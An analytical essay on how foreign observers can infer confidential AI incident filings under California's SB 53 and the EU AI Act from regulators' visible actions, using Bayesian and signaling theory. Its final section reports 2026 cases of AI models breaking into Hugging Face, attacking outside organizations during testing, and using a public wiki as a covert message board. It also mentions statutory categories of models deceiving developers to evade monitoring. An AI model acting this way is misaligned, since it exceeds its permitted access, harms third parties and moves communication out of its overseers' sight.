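# Inferring the contents of confidential AI filings from regulators' visible actions

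## What developers file in confidence and what regulators show

California and the European Union require companies that build the most capable AI models to report dangerous incidents to government and to document or summarize their risk assessments. The EU also requires them to answer officials' questions. The same laws keep most of this material secret, and a document kept secret in this way is a *confidential filing*. Other governments cannot read the filing, but they can see what the regulator does next. It may demand more documents, sue, impose a fine, rewrite its guidance, talk to a journalist or decline to comment. A *visible action* is any public act or statement like these that may reflect a filing. Foreign ministries face the practical and fairly new problem of inferring a filing's contents from such actions.

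A case from August 2026 shows the difficulty. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, confirmed that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had just used its new powers under the AI Act for the first time. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, some developers of the "most advanced" models had received formal questions about security and risk. Virkkunen did not name them. She said the Commission had not sent the questions to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them for months. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

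An analyst in a foreign ministry outside the EU who read this the next morning would have had three possible explanations to consider. Several AI labs had suffered well-publicized security incidents a few weeks before, so the Commission may have been following up a report that one of them had filed. It may just as easily have been reacting to press coverage. Or it may have been setting a baseline, as any new supervisor does in its first month. Christoph (2026) had described this option in May in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, where the regulator could either question every company that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice or wait for a specific failure. A list of recipients might have been the one clue, but Virkkunen's remark about close contact makes it hard to interpret, because a developer missing from the list may have had nothing to explain or may have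 already explained a great deal. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was naming OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies under investigation by mid-October, too late for the ministry, which needed a view in August.

A ministry has to judge whether a rival country's developers have their models under control. If a leading foreign lab has lost control of a model, the danger extends beyond that country, and the ministry may want to tighten its own defences, restrict the model at home or raise the matter privately. If it mistakes a routine questionnaire for an emergency, it may do these things needlessly and strain relations. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by a Carnegie Endowment writing group that included Ziosi, expects many governments to want confidence that a model has undergone proper safety testing before they allow its deployment, or to want incident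 reports when a model does serious harm on their territory. A *foreign observer*, meaning a government (or analysts serving one) with no legal access to the filing, has to rely on regulators' visible actions.

Such an observer may want to know four things. *Existence* is whether a developer made a filing. *Subject* is what the filing concerns, for example the theft of a model or a model's evasion of monitoring. *Severity* is how serious the matter was. *Adequacy* is whether the regulator found the developer's safeguards sufficient. A visible action can be strong evidence about one of these and almost no evidence about another. Virkkunen's confirmation made it very likely that filings about security would soon exist, since the companies' answers would be filings. It was much weaker evidence that an incident report had prompted the questions. It was almost no evidence about adequacy, because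 a regulator normally asks a developer questions before judging its safeguards.

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. The act (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have heavier duties. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of confidential filing under the act.

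One confidential filing is the incident report, which a frontier developer must submit within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer may amend it later. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority may be a police or public safety agency, so the most urgent disclosures may go somewhere other than the Office of Emergency Services. Both deadlines run from discovery, so an observer who knows only when an event took place cannot tell when a report was due.

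*Critical safety incident* is a narrow term. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorized access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour), if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from the materialization of a "catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

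A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.

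Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that amendments narrowed the bill by limiting some categories to incidents that cause harm. If someone stole the weights of a leading model and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably not have to file an incident report with California, so a foreign observer who reads about such a theft cannot assume that a filing exists. But if the observer does establish that a developer filed a report that met the definition, the incident was almost certainly grave, because little else qualifies.

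The other filing is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its own models. It is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates to the Office. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but the amended bill replaced publication with confidential summaries, as the Assembly committee noted. Because the summaries arrive on a schedule, an observer can usually assume they exist but doesn't know what they contain. Their content may matter more than an incident report would, because developers often run their strongest models internally before releasing them, or instead of releasing them.

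Both filings are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the law that lets citizens request government documents. The legislature's stated reason was that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The Office must also limit access to internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the secure portal where developers submit their filings and members of the public can report incidents. The Office must review developers' incident reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

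The Office or California's Attorney General may share confidential incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The provision does not list foreign governments or mention the internal-use summaries. A federal action could therefore rest on a report filed in California, with no visible sign of the connection. The Office may also designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to California's, even if that rule requires no report to the state, and developers may then comply by following the federal rule. If that happens, the absence of any public sign from California will be even weaker evidence that no incident occurred.

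California takes few visible actions. The Office must give the legislature a yearly report that summarizes incident filings in aggregate, with names removed. The state's registry, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers and can reach $1 million per violation. Grounds for a suit include a missing report, a materially false statement about catastrophic risk and a developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. A developer that reports a severe incident on time has met its reporting duty, so a lawsuit is better evidence about compliance than about the incident's severity. SB 53 does not let the state order a shutdown. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework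 is getting even stronger* (2026) includes that power among its recommendations, which are not yet law.

### The European Union

The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers and gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026.

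The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that all providers of general-purpose AI models must document certain information about their models and supply it to the authorities or to companies that build on the models. The AI Office can issue a *request for information*, a formal demand for documents or answers, to compel a provider to hand over technical documentation, training data summaries and model reports. The first requests were dated 24 August 2026, and Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. In California, developers file before any visible action occurs, whereas a European request is often the visible action that prompts the filing.

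Incident reports do follow the Californian order. Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, a provider of a model with systemic risk must report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act doesn't set a number of days. The code of practice ties the deadline to the incident's severity, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

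A *serious incident* is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes. The first, as the law firm Freshfields summarizes it, is death or serious harm to a person. The others are serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The drafters wrote this definition for AI systems (finished products), and how it applies to the underlying models is less settled. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covered high-risk systems but not the duty of model providers. The Commission has also published a reporting template for model providers, in which it made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

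The European definition is broader than California's in most respects. It covers a single death that a model indirectly causes, and serious property damage far below $1 billion. On its face, however, it does not cover a model that deceives its developer without causing any of the four outcomes, while California's does. The same event can therefore require a filing in Brussels but not in Sacramento, or the reverse, so an observer can infer little from one regulator acting when the other does not.

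Accidents during testing are a harder case. The amended Act, as compiled by Osborne Clarke (2026), still exempts models created and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Euronews reported that the October investigations raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. California's form, by contrast, includes an explicit question about internal use. Until the European question is settled, a developer that reports a testing accident to the AI Office may be meeting a legal duty or just being careful, and the absence of a report would prove little.

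Everything that the AI Office obtains under Article 55 falls under the duty of confidentiality in the EU AI Act's *Article 78*. Officials must protect trade secrets, the effectiveness of investigations, public and national security, and the conduct of legal proceedings. They must also delete data once they no longer need it for its original purpose, so some files may be gone before anyone can check an observer's guesses against them. The duty does not prevent authorities from issuing warnings. It also allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators of non-EU countries that have confidentiality arrangements with them. A government with such an arrangement may not need to guess what a filing contains. The problem of inference is worst for governments without one, which are likely to include the EU's rivals.

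The AI Office can do far more in public than its Californian counterpart. According to Christoph, the Office can evaluate a model itself, with access that may extend to source code, if documents do not settle a matter or if the independent experts on the Act's Scientific Panel raise an alert about systemic risk. It can then require the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or in the extreme case to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before evaluating the model or imposing these requirements, and the Commission can make any promises the provider makes in that dialogue legally binding and close the matter. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

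### Other American regimes

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's pattern of transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) observes. New York allows 72 hours for an incident report, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Both laws take effect at the start of 2027, so neither had compelled a filing by early December 2026.

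The federal government relies on a nominally voluntary framework under which developers give it access to top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that the administration was still declining to release information about the framework.

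### From filing to visible action

The table lists the visible actions that can follow each type of filing. Officials' remarks and refusals to comment can follow any filing.

| Confidential filing | Recipient and timing | Visible actions that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| California: critical safety incident report | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days from discovery; a suitable authority, 24 hours, if there is imminent danger to life | Count in the yearly aggregate report; Attorney General's lawsuit; federal action, if the state shares the report |
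| California: internal-use risk summary | Office of Emergency Services, about every three months | Attorney General's lawsuit over a missing summary or a false statement |
| EU: model documentation | AI Office, on demand | Further request for information; evaluation of the model; fine |
| EU: serious-incident report | AI Office, without undue delay | Request for information; evaluation; public warning; order to mitigate, restrict, withdraw or recall; fine; revised guidance |
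| EU: answers to a request for information | AI Office, after the request | Second request; evaluation; order to take measures; fine |
| New York and Illinois: incident reports | State authorities, from January 2027; 72 hours in New York | State enforcement |
| US federal: pre-release access to a model | Federal government, up to 30 days before release | Delayed or limited release; export-control order |

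Every action in the right-hand column can also have an *outside trigger*, a cause other than the filing, such as a press report, a complaint or political pressure. Outside triggers may even be the usual cause in California. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI was arguing against the law as a national model and had reason to stress its gaps, but the statute's text supports this objection. It requires the Office to review incident reports and gives the Office no power to inspect a developer.

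The AI Office can carry out inspections, and it also invites reports from outsiders that could prompt it to act. It runs one tool for complaints, another for whistleblowers and a separate channel for companies that build on others' models, and it keeps what it receives confidential. Its actions can also depend on whether a developer has signed the code of practice. Christoph notes that the Commission's guidelines promise more trust to companies that sign and more information requests to those that do not. Meta, the most prominent company outside the code when Christoph wrote in May 2026, could therefore expect more questions than its competitors even if its filings were identical to theirs.

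The internal-use summaries are the filings least connected to anything regulators do in public. No aggregate report covers them, and the state can sue over one only if it is missing or deficient, or if the developer has made a false statement. A large developer could report rising danger from an unreleased model for several quarters in a row while fully complying with SB 53, and the law would not require California to do anything that a foreign ministry could see.

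## Theory: when an action carries information about an unseen filing

A foreign observer who wants to know whether developers reported a grave incident last quarter has two things to go on. One is a rough idea of how often such reports arrive, and the other is a rough idea of how the regulator behaves when they do and when they don't. Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, combines them. It is simplest with odds, which set the chance that something is true against the chance that it is false, so that a 10 percent chance becomes odds of 1 to 9:

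*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a visible action if the filing contains one thing, divided by its probability if the filing contains another. A ratio above 1 raises the observer's estimate that the filing contains the first thing, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. If the ratio is 1, even a dramatic action gives the observer no evidence about which it contains.

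### Action and silence in a quiet quarter

In an illustrative case, an observer initially puts the chance that the quarter's filings include a grave incident at 10 percent. The regulator takes some public step with probability 0.30 if they do and 0.03 if they don't, perhaps because a routine check was due. The likelihood ratio of a public step is 0.30 divided by 0.03, or 10. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio gives odds of 10 to 9, or a probability of about 53 percent.

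If the regulator stays silent, the estimate falls only to about 7.4 percent, because silence has a probability of 0.70 after a grave filing and 0.97 otherwise, a ratio of 0.72. Silence changes the estimate so little because this regulator is nearly always silent. On these figures it acts in fewer than 6 quarters out of 100, and even a grave filing usually leads to nothing that an outsider can see. Silence would be real reassurance only if the regulator almost always acted after a grave filing. If it did so 95 times out of 100, a quiet quarter would bring the estimate below 1 percent.

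The first month of silence after a filing provides most of the evidence that silence can provide. A regulator that keeps quiet in January because of a confidentiality rule has the same rule in April. If the observer treated four silent months after the same filing as independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 0.72, the estimate would fall too far, to about 3 percent.

These probabilities are hard to estimate for AI regulators, which have short records, and some errors matter more than others. If the chance of action after a grave filing is really 0.40 instead of 0.30, the estimated probability of a grave filing, given an action, rises from 53 to 60 percent. If the chance of action without a grave filing is really 0.10 instead of 0.03, that estimate drops from 53 to 25 percent. An analyst's time is therefore better spent working out how often the regulator takes such action without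 a grave filing.

### Outside triggers

Outside triggers make a regulator more likely to act even when its filings contain no grave incident. Suppose a safety incident is already in the newspapers, and the resulting pressure leads the regulator to act with probability 0.6 if the filings include a grave incident and 0.5 if they do not. The ratio of these probabilities falls to 1.2. The regulator's action then raises the estimated probability of a grave incident in the filings from 10 percent to about 12 percent, whereas the same action in a quiet quarter raised it to 53 percent.

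The press report may itself be good evidence. An observer should revise the estimate first for the report and then for whatever the regulator's action adds. If the report alone justified an estimate of 40 percent, the action would raise it to 44 percent. A ministry that treats the report and the regulator's reaction to it as independent confirmations counts the report twice.

Research on regulators in other fields gives reason to expect this pattern. In *Taking Stock*, a review of work on how regulatory agencies communicate, Maor writes that news media can set off formal accountability processes as well as report on them. An agency that feels watched by the public has a reason to act visibly, whether or not the confidential filing is alarming.

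Even an unlikely outside trigger makes an action much less informative. If the quiet quarter also has a 10 percent chance that something the observer can't see, such as a whistleblower's complaint, prompts the regulator to act, the probabilities of action become 0.37 and 0.127. Their ratio falls from 10 to 2.9, and the estimate after an action is 24 percent.

| Situation (starting estimate 10%) | Chance of action if a grave incident was in the filings | Chance of action if not | Likelihood ratio of action | Estimate after action | Estimate after silence |
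|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet quarter | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 | 53% | 7.4% |
| Quiet quarter, with a 10% chance of a hidden outside trigger | 0.37 | 0.127 | 2.9 | 24% | 7.4% |
| Incident already in the news | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 12% | 8.2% |
| Regulator that almost always acts on grave filings | 0.95 | 0.03 | 32 | 78% | 0.6% |

An observer can recover some of the lost information by describing the action more narrowly. Press coverage is a good explanation for a regulator sending questions, but a poor one if the questions are about a model that no journalist had mentioned. If a regulator would ask such questions with probability 0.10 after a grave filing and 0.01 otherwise, the likelihood ratio is back to 10, even during heavy press coverage. Timing can help in the same way, since an action taken before the first press report cannot be a response to it. A complaint could still explain either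 the narrower questions or the early action.

An action also has a different ratio for each of the observer's questions. A leaked demand for a developer's records on protecting model weights might have a ratio of 20 for subject (security rather than, say, biological risk), 3 for severity and just over 1 for adequacy.

### When the sign is unclear

In the cases so far, an action has always been evidence of a problem, though of uncertain strength. Sometimes the direction of the evidence is uncertain too. When a regulator suspends a model, the model may be unusually dangerous, or the regulator may be unusually watchful and the model no worse than those sold in neighboring jurisdictions.

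The same example can show both effects. Suppose the observer doesn't know whether the regulator is watchful or lax and thinks each equally likely. A watchful regulator acts publicly with probability 0.57 after a grave filing and 0.055 otherwise. For a lax one the figures are 0.03 and 0.005. These average out to the original 0.30 and 0.03, so an action still raises the chance of a grave incident to 53 percent, but it also raises the chance that the regulator is watchful from 50 to 93 percent. The chance both that the incident is grave and that the regulator is lax, which is probably the case a ministry should fear most, falls from 5 percent to 2.6 percent. The action therefore gives a ministry more reason to block the model at home, but also more reason to trust the other country's supervision.

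At least one published index counts interventions in a country's favour. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, uses public evidence to assess 24 countries on 22 indicators. For the indicator on control over deployment, a country can reach the top two of five tiers only if an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since the start of 2024, and five countries reach them. The top two tiers for laws and policies require at least one penalty, ban, investigation or regulatory meeting over a specific product.

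This is a reasonable way to measure whether powers exist in practice, and the index does not add its grades into an overall ranking. But a country cannot score above the third tier on deployment control if its developers never gave anyone cause to suspend a model. The same limit applies if its regulator settles grave cases entirely in private, because the evidence has to be public. The index warns that a failure to find evidence doesn't prove that a country lacks the arrangement. One of its incident-reporting measures credits official responses to incidents already listed in public databases, which are outside triggers almost by definition. A foreign observer should not use a good grade to infer what developers have been filing.

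An intervention can also reveal the regulator's own earlier mistake. *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance* (Morrison and White, 2013) models a banking regulator that tries to keep unsound banks out of the market. If it closes a weak bank, depositors learn that its screening is worse than they had thought, and they may withdraw money from other banks it approved. The regulator may therefore secretly let the weak bank stay open, a practice called forbearance. In the model, this serves the public only if the regulator's reputation is middling. With a strong reputation, it can close the bank without causing a panic, and with a very weak one, the banks it approved are not worth protecting.

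Morrison and White use the model to explain a puzzle from the financial crisis. When the Bank of England announced emergency funding for Northern Rock, depositors ran. HBOS and RBS, two larger British banks, received secret support and suffered no such run. An observer who took official silence as a sign that HBOS and RBS were healthy would have been wrong.

This mechanism should fit AI best where officials see a model before the public does and influence its release, as under the American federal framework, because a later withdrawal would reflect badly on the officials who let the model through. It fits the EU and California less well, since developers there do not need a regulator's approval to release a general-purpose model. If a regulator publicized small cases and kept grave ones quiet, a public action could be evidence against a grave filing. For example, if the chance of public action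 were 0.01 after a grave filing and 0.03 otherwise, an action would lower the observer's estimate of the probability of a grave filing from 10 percent to under 4 percent.

### Costly actions

Scholars of international politics have worked on a similar problem for decades, because governments must constantly judge each other's intentions from what they can see. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. The profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* describes signals as indications of intent that an actor can give "on the cheap". Indices are evidence of expected behaviour that is hard to fake, either because it requires too much sacrifice or because it is too much a part of how the actor works.

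A spokesperson's assurance that the regulator is "following the matter closely" is a signal in this sense. A regulator's decision to move a dozen engineers onto one developer's case, or to tell its own civil servants to stop using a model, is much closer to an index, because it disrupts the regulator's work and would be odd to do for show. The technical content of a formal question can also be an index, because officials usually cannot ask precisely about a failure they have never heard of.

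An index is limited because it gives direct evidence only about the regulator. Moving the engineers shows that the regulator is worried, but the observer must still work out whether the cause was a filing, a newspaper story or a minister. An index can also become less informative once the regulator realizes that foreign analysts read its job advertisements and starts wording them more blandly.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can *sink costs* by spending resources up front, as when they mobilize troops. Or they can *tie their hands* by creating a penalty they will suffer only if they fail to follow through, typically imposed by their own public. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, because an actor who doesn't intend to follow through will not accept the expense or risk the penalty.

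Regulators can both sink costs and tie their own hands. A full technical evaluation of a model sinks costs because it uses up months of scarce expert time whatever it finds. A public ultimatum ties the regulator's hands. If a regulator threatens to restrict a model unless the developer fixes a fault by 1 March, and then lets the date pass, it will have to explain itself to legislators and to every other developer it supervises. On Fearon's logic, an observer should take either action more seriously than a letter.

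Later work weakens the no-bluffing result. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilizing troops sinks costs and also ties hands, because it raises the chance of winning. He finds that bluffing then becomes possible. Fearon had already been puzzled that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the models doesn't seem to operate in every real case.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two kinds of cost. Installment costs are fixed costs that fall due in the future, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the actor can recover them by carrying out the threat or promise. A permanent inspection team assigned to one developer would be an installment cost. It is harder to find an example of a reducible cost, but a testing facility that is useful only if the regulator goes ahead with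 its evaluation comes close. In Quek's experiments, sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low.

Those experiments measured what people found credible, which can differ from what deserved belief. Still, they suggest it is sensible to give almost no weight to procedural steps that take a regulator little effort, and to greatly revise beliefs about a filing only when the regulator takes a step that harms its own interests.

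The burden of taking an action separates grave cases from trivial ones only if it falls on the regulator, and only if the regulator would bear it in grave cases but not in trivial ones. A large fine hurts the developer, but the regulator mainly has to pay for litigation, and the fine may even be popular. Suspending a national champion's flagship model takes political courage, while suspending a foreign competitor's may take none, so the same order can have very different likelihood ratios depending on whose model it is.

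The regulator also has a different purpose from Fearon's leaders, who are trying to convince a rival government of something. A regulator that orders an evaluation is usually trying to find out whether a model is safe. It has little reason to bluff a foreign ministry it isn't thinking about, so its costly actions are more trustworthy in that respect. But the size of the cost need not be related to the question the ministry wants answered.

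### Cheap statements

Much of what regulators do in public is talk that takes almost no money or effort, which economists call "cheap talk". Farrell and Rabin (1996) argued in *Cheap Talk* that economists tended to assume, wrongly, either that such talk works well or that nobody should ever believe it.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. A sender knows a value that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver's response affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the value falls in. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more information the sender can convey.

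Applied to filings, the usual textbook version assumes that severity is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100 and that each side's loss grows with the square of the error. In this example, the regulator wants a foreign ministry to believe that matters are 5 points milder than they are, perhaps to avoid a diplomatic fuss. If *b* is this bias as a share of the scale, the regulator can make *N* distinct credible statements only when 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. With *b* at 0.05, it can make at most three. "Minor" then covers severities from 0 to about 53, "serious" from about 53 to 87, and "grave" from about 87 to 100.

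Only coarse categories are credible, because the regulator would always shade a finer answer down a little, while shading by a whole category would overshoot. For example, suppose the regulator wants the ministry to treat a filing at 60 as 55. If it said "minor", the ministry would assume about 27, the middle of that range. If it said "serious", the ministry would assume 70, which is closer to what the regulator wants. With a bias of 25 points or more, no statement is credible.

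So a regulator with even a mild wish to calm people will use reassuring language for a very wide range of incidents. An official who says that an incident "posed no immediate risk" may be honest, but the phrase could apply to more than half of the possible cases. A statement that an incident was grave is more precise, because the regulator had good reason to choose a softer word.

More talk may not help. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* lecture explains that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages mean nothing and listeners rightly ignore them. Informative talk requires some overlap between what the two sides want. Two governments that both fear the loss of control of an advanced model have such an overlap, at least on that danger. The overlap is much smaller if one suspects the other of wanting an excuse to ban its products.

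### Several audiences at once

The textbook model has one listener, but a regulator has many, including the developers it supervises, its legislature, courts that may review its decisions, investors, journalists and voters. A foreign ministry is usually one of the less important audiences to the regulator.

A second audience can make a regulator's public statements better or worse evidence. The economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that it can keep a speaker honest if the two audiences give the speaker opposing incentives. An AI regulator that exaggerates an incident may frighten the public, and one that plays it down may encourage other developers to relax, so a statement made to both may be more candid than a private statement to either. But a regulator may also be unable to say credibly in public what it could credibly tell one listener alone.

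Actions also have several audiences. *Information Management in Banking Crises* (Shapiro and Skeie, 2013) studies a regulator watched by depositors, who may run if they expect no rescue, and by banks, which may gamble if they expect one. Outsiders do not know how costly it is for the regulator to supply capital. A regulator that could easily afford to rescue a bad bank may decline in order to look tough, while one that can barely afford a rescue may go ahead to calm depositors. Both decisions are made partly with the next bank in mind, so an outsider who treated them as judgments of the current bank would be misled.

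An AI regulator with its first big case has a similar reason to make an example of a developer. It could also be lenient to avoid scaring off investment. AI has no close equivalent of a bank run, so its regulators may have less reason to be reassuring than financial regulators do. Even so, a first penalty seems a poor guide to how severe the incident was.

Shapiro and Skeie also find that regulators run more informative stress tests when the market is already pessimistic, because credible detail then protects healthy banks. If AI regulators do the same, they will publish the most after confidence has fallen. A sudden increase in official detail would then be only weak evidence that the filings had got worse.

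A regulator's audience can also explain its silence. Maor, Gilad and Ben-Nun Bloom (2013), in *Organizational Reputation, Regulatory Talk, and Strategic Silence*, analysed how Israel's banking regulator responded to public expressions of opinion between 1998 and mid-2009. It tended to stay silent on issues where its reputation was strong or which lay outside its jurisdiction, and to respond on core issues where its reputation was weaker or still forming. The study covers only one regulator, and most of the opinions were not about secret files. Even so, the pattern should worry anyone who reads silence as a clue, because how secure the regulator felt predicted whether it stayed silent.

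The content of replies varied in a similar way. Later work on the same regulator, summarized in Maor's review, found that it was readier to admit problems when critics called it too lenient, though it mostly blamed others for them. When critics accused it of overregulating, it tended to deny the charge. This suggests that a new AI regulator, which still has to build a reputation in nearly everything it does, would reply to criticism often and in a tone that depends heavily on who is complaining.

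### Why silence is seldom a confession

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a famous argument that silence should be very revealing. They assumed that people can withhold information but cannot lie about it, an assumption that *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts with cheap talk. A regulator that could release a filing, or an authenticated summary of one, would be in this position.

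Suppose a filing has a severity grade from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and the regulator wants outsiders to think the grade is low. If it always stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average, 5.5, so a regulator with a grade of 5 or less would do better to publish. But once those regulators publish, silence implies a grade between 6 and 10, with an average of 8, so a regulator with a 6 or 7 should publish too. The average grade among those still silent then rises to 9, which gives a regulator with an 8 reason to publish, and then to 9.5, which does the same for a regulator with a 9. Eventually only a regulator with a 10 stays silent, and outsiders can infer the grade from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

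Foreign observers cannot count on this process to reveal what AI filings contain. The accounting theorist Ronald Dye explained in 1985 that it often fails because outsiders may not know whether there is anything to disclose. If the regulator in the example has no graded filing half the time and cannot prove that it has none, silence can come from regulators with nothing to show as well as from those with something to hide. The process then stops early. Regulators with grades from 1 to 6 publish, and those with grades from 7 to 10 keep quiet. Outsiders who meet silence assume an average grade of about 6.4, only slightly worse than the 5.5 they started with, and the four worst grades stay hidden.

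Dye's condition fits incident reports well. They arrive irregularly and an outsider rarely knows whether one exists, so a regulator's silence after a bad report can look the same as its silence in a quarter when nobody filed. California's internal-use summaries are filed on a schedule, so they do not meet the condition and Dye's explanation for silence does not apply to them.

Unravelling still doesn't follow, because the regulator isn't free to publish. Confidentiality rules bar officials from releasing reassuring and alarming filings alike, and when the law forces silence in both cases, the likelihood ratio of silence is 1. Unravelling also depends on the sender wanting to look good to the audience, and a regulator may care much more about keeping developers willing to report honestly than about reassuring a foreign ministry.

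The argument may apply better to the developers. The confidentiality rules bind officials but do not obviously stop a company from announcing that it had no critical safety incidents to report last quarter. If most large developers routinely said so, one that suddenly stopped would attract attention. Trade secrets and legal caution would be plausible reasons for its silence, but less plausible each time its competitors made the announcement.

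Regulators can start a small version of the same process by accident. Suppose a regulator truthfully denies five rumours of serious incidents over a year, then declines to comment on a sixth. Each denial was harmless on its own, but together they showed that the regulator denies false rumours, so its refusal to comment comes close to confirming the sixth. A regulator can avoid this by declining to comment on any rumour, true or false, provided it can commit to that rule and keep to it even when a denial would be convenient.

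## What the EU AI Office's requests and statements revealed in 2026

When journalists asked about particular AI incidents in 2026, European Commission spokespeople confirmed that OpenAI had reported one, said that it had not formally reported another, and refused to say when a report had arrived. These answers and the AI Office's first requests for information form a short public record from July to early December. Observers can check much of it against statements by developers, outside researchers and lawyers.

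### Incident reports the Commission confirmed or denied

Two accidents made the news in July. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said a Claude model had attacked three outside organizations during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). On 31 July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) quoted senior Commission officials as saying that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. The officials were responding to public news reports, so their remarks were not evidence that anyone had filed anything.

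The Commission then confirmed that OpenAI had notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face incident. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, cites the Commission's video service for this, and Euractiv had reported the notification by 26 August. Public evidence of a filing's existence and subject is rarely stronger than this. The confirmation added little about the incident's severity, because OpenAI had already described the incident in public, and nothing about whether the report was adequate, because an official can acknowledge receiving a report without having formed a view of it.

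In the next case, press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI filed an incident report. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a German-language wiki as a message board. Two days later the Commission told Reuters that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it, according to the timeline in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says OpenAI did not report the wiki incident. Both accounts seem to rest on remarks by the Commission's press service. A reporter may have mistaken a comment about the Hugging Face report for one about the wiki, or OpenAI may have sent something that one official counted as an incident report and another did not.

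Legal reasoning would not have settled whether OpenAI had filed a report. Bas Hennis, a consultant on AI compliance, argued in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (7 September 2026) that the wiki incident fell below the Act's reporting threshold. Hennis published *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* the next day. An observer who had concluded from the statute that no filing existed would have had to reverse that conclusion within a day, and consider reversing it again ten days later.

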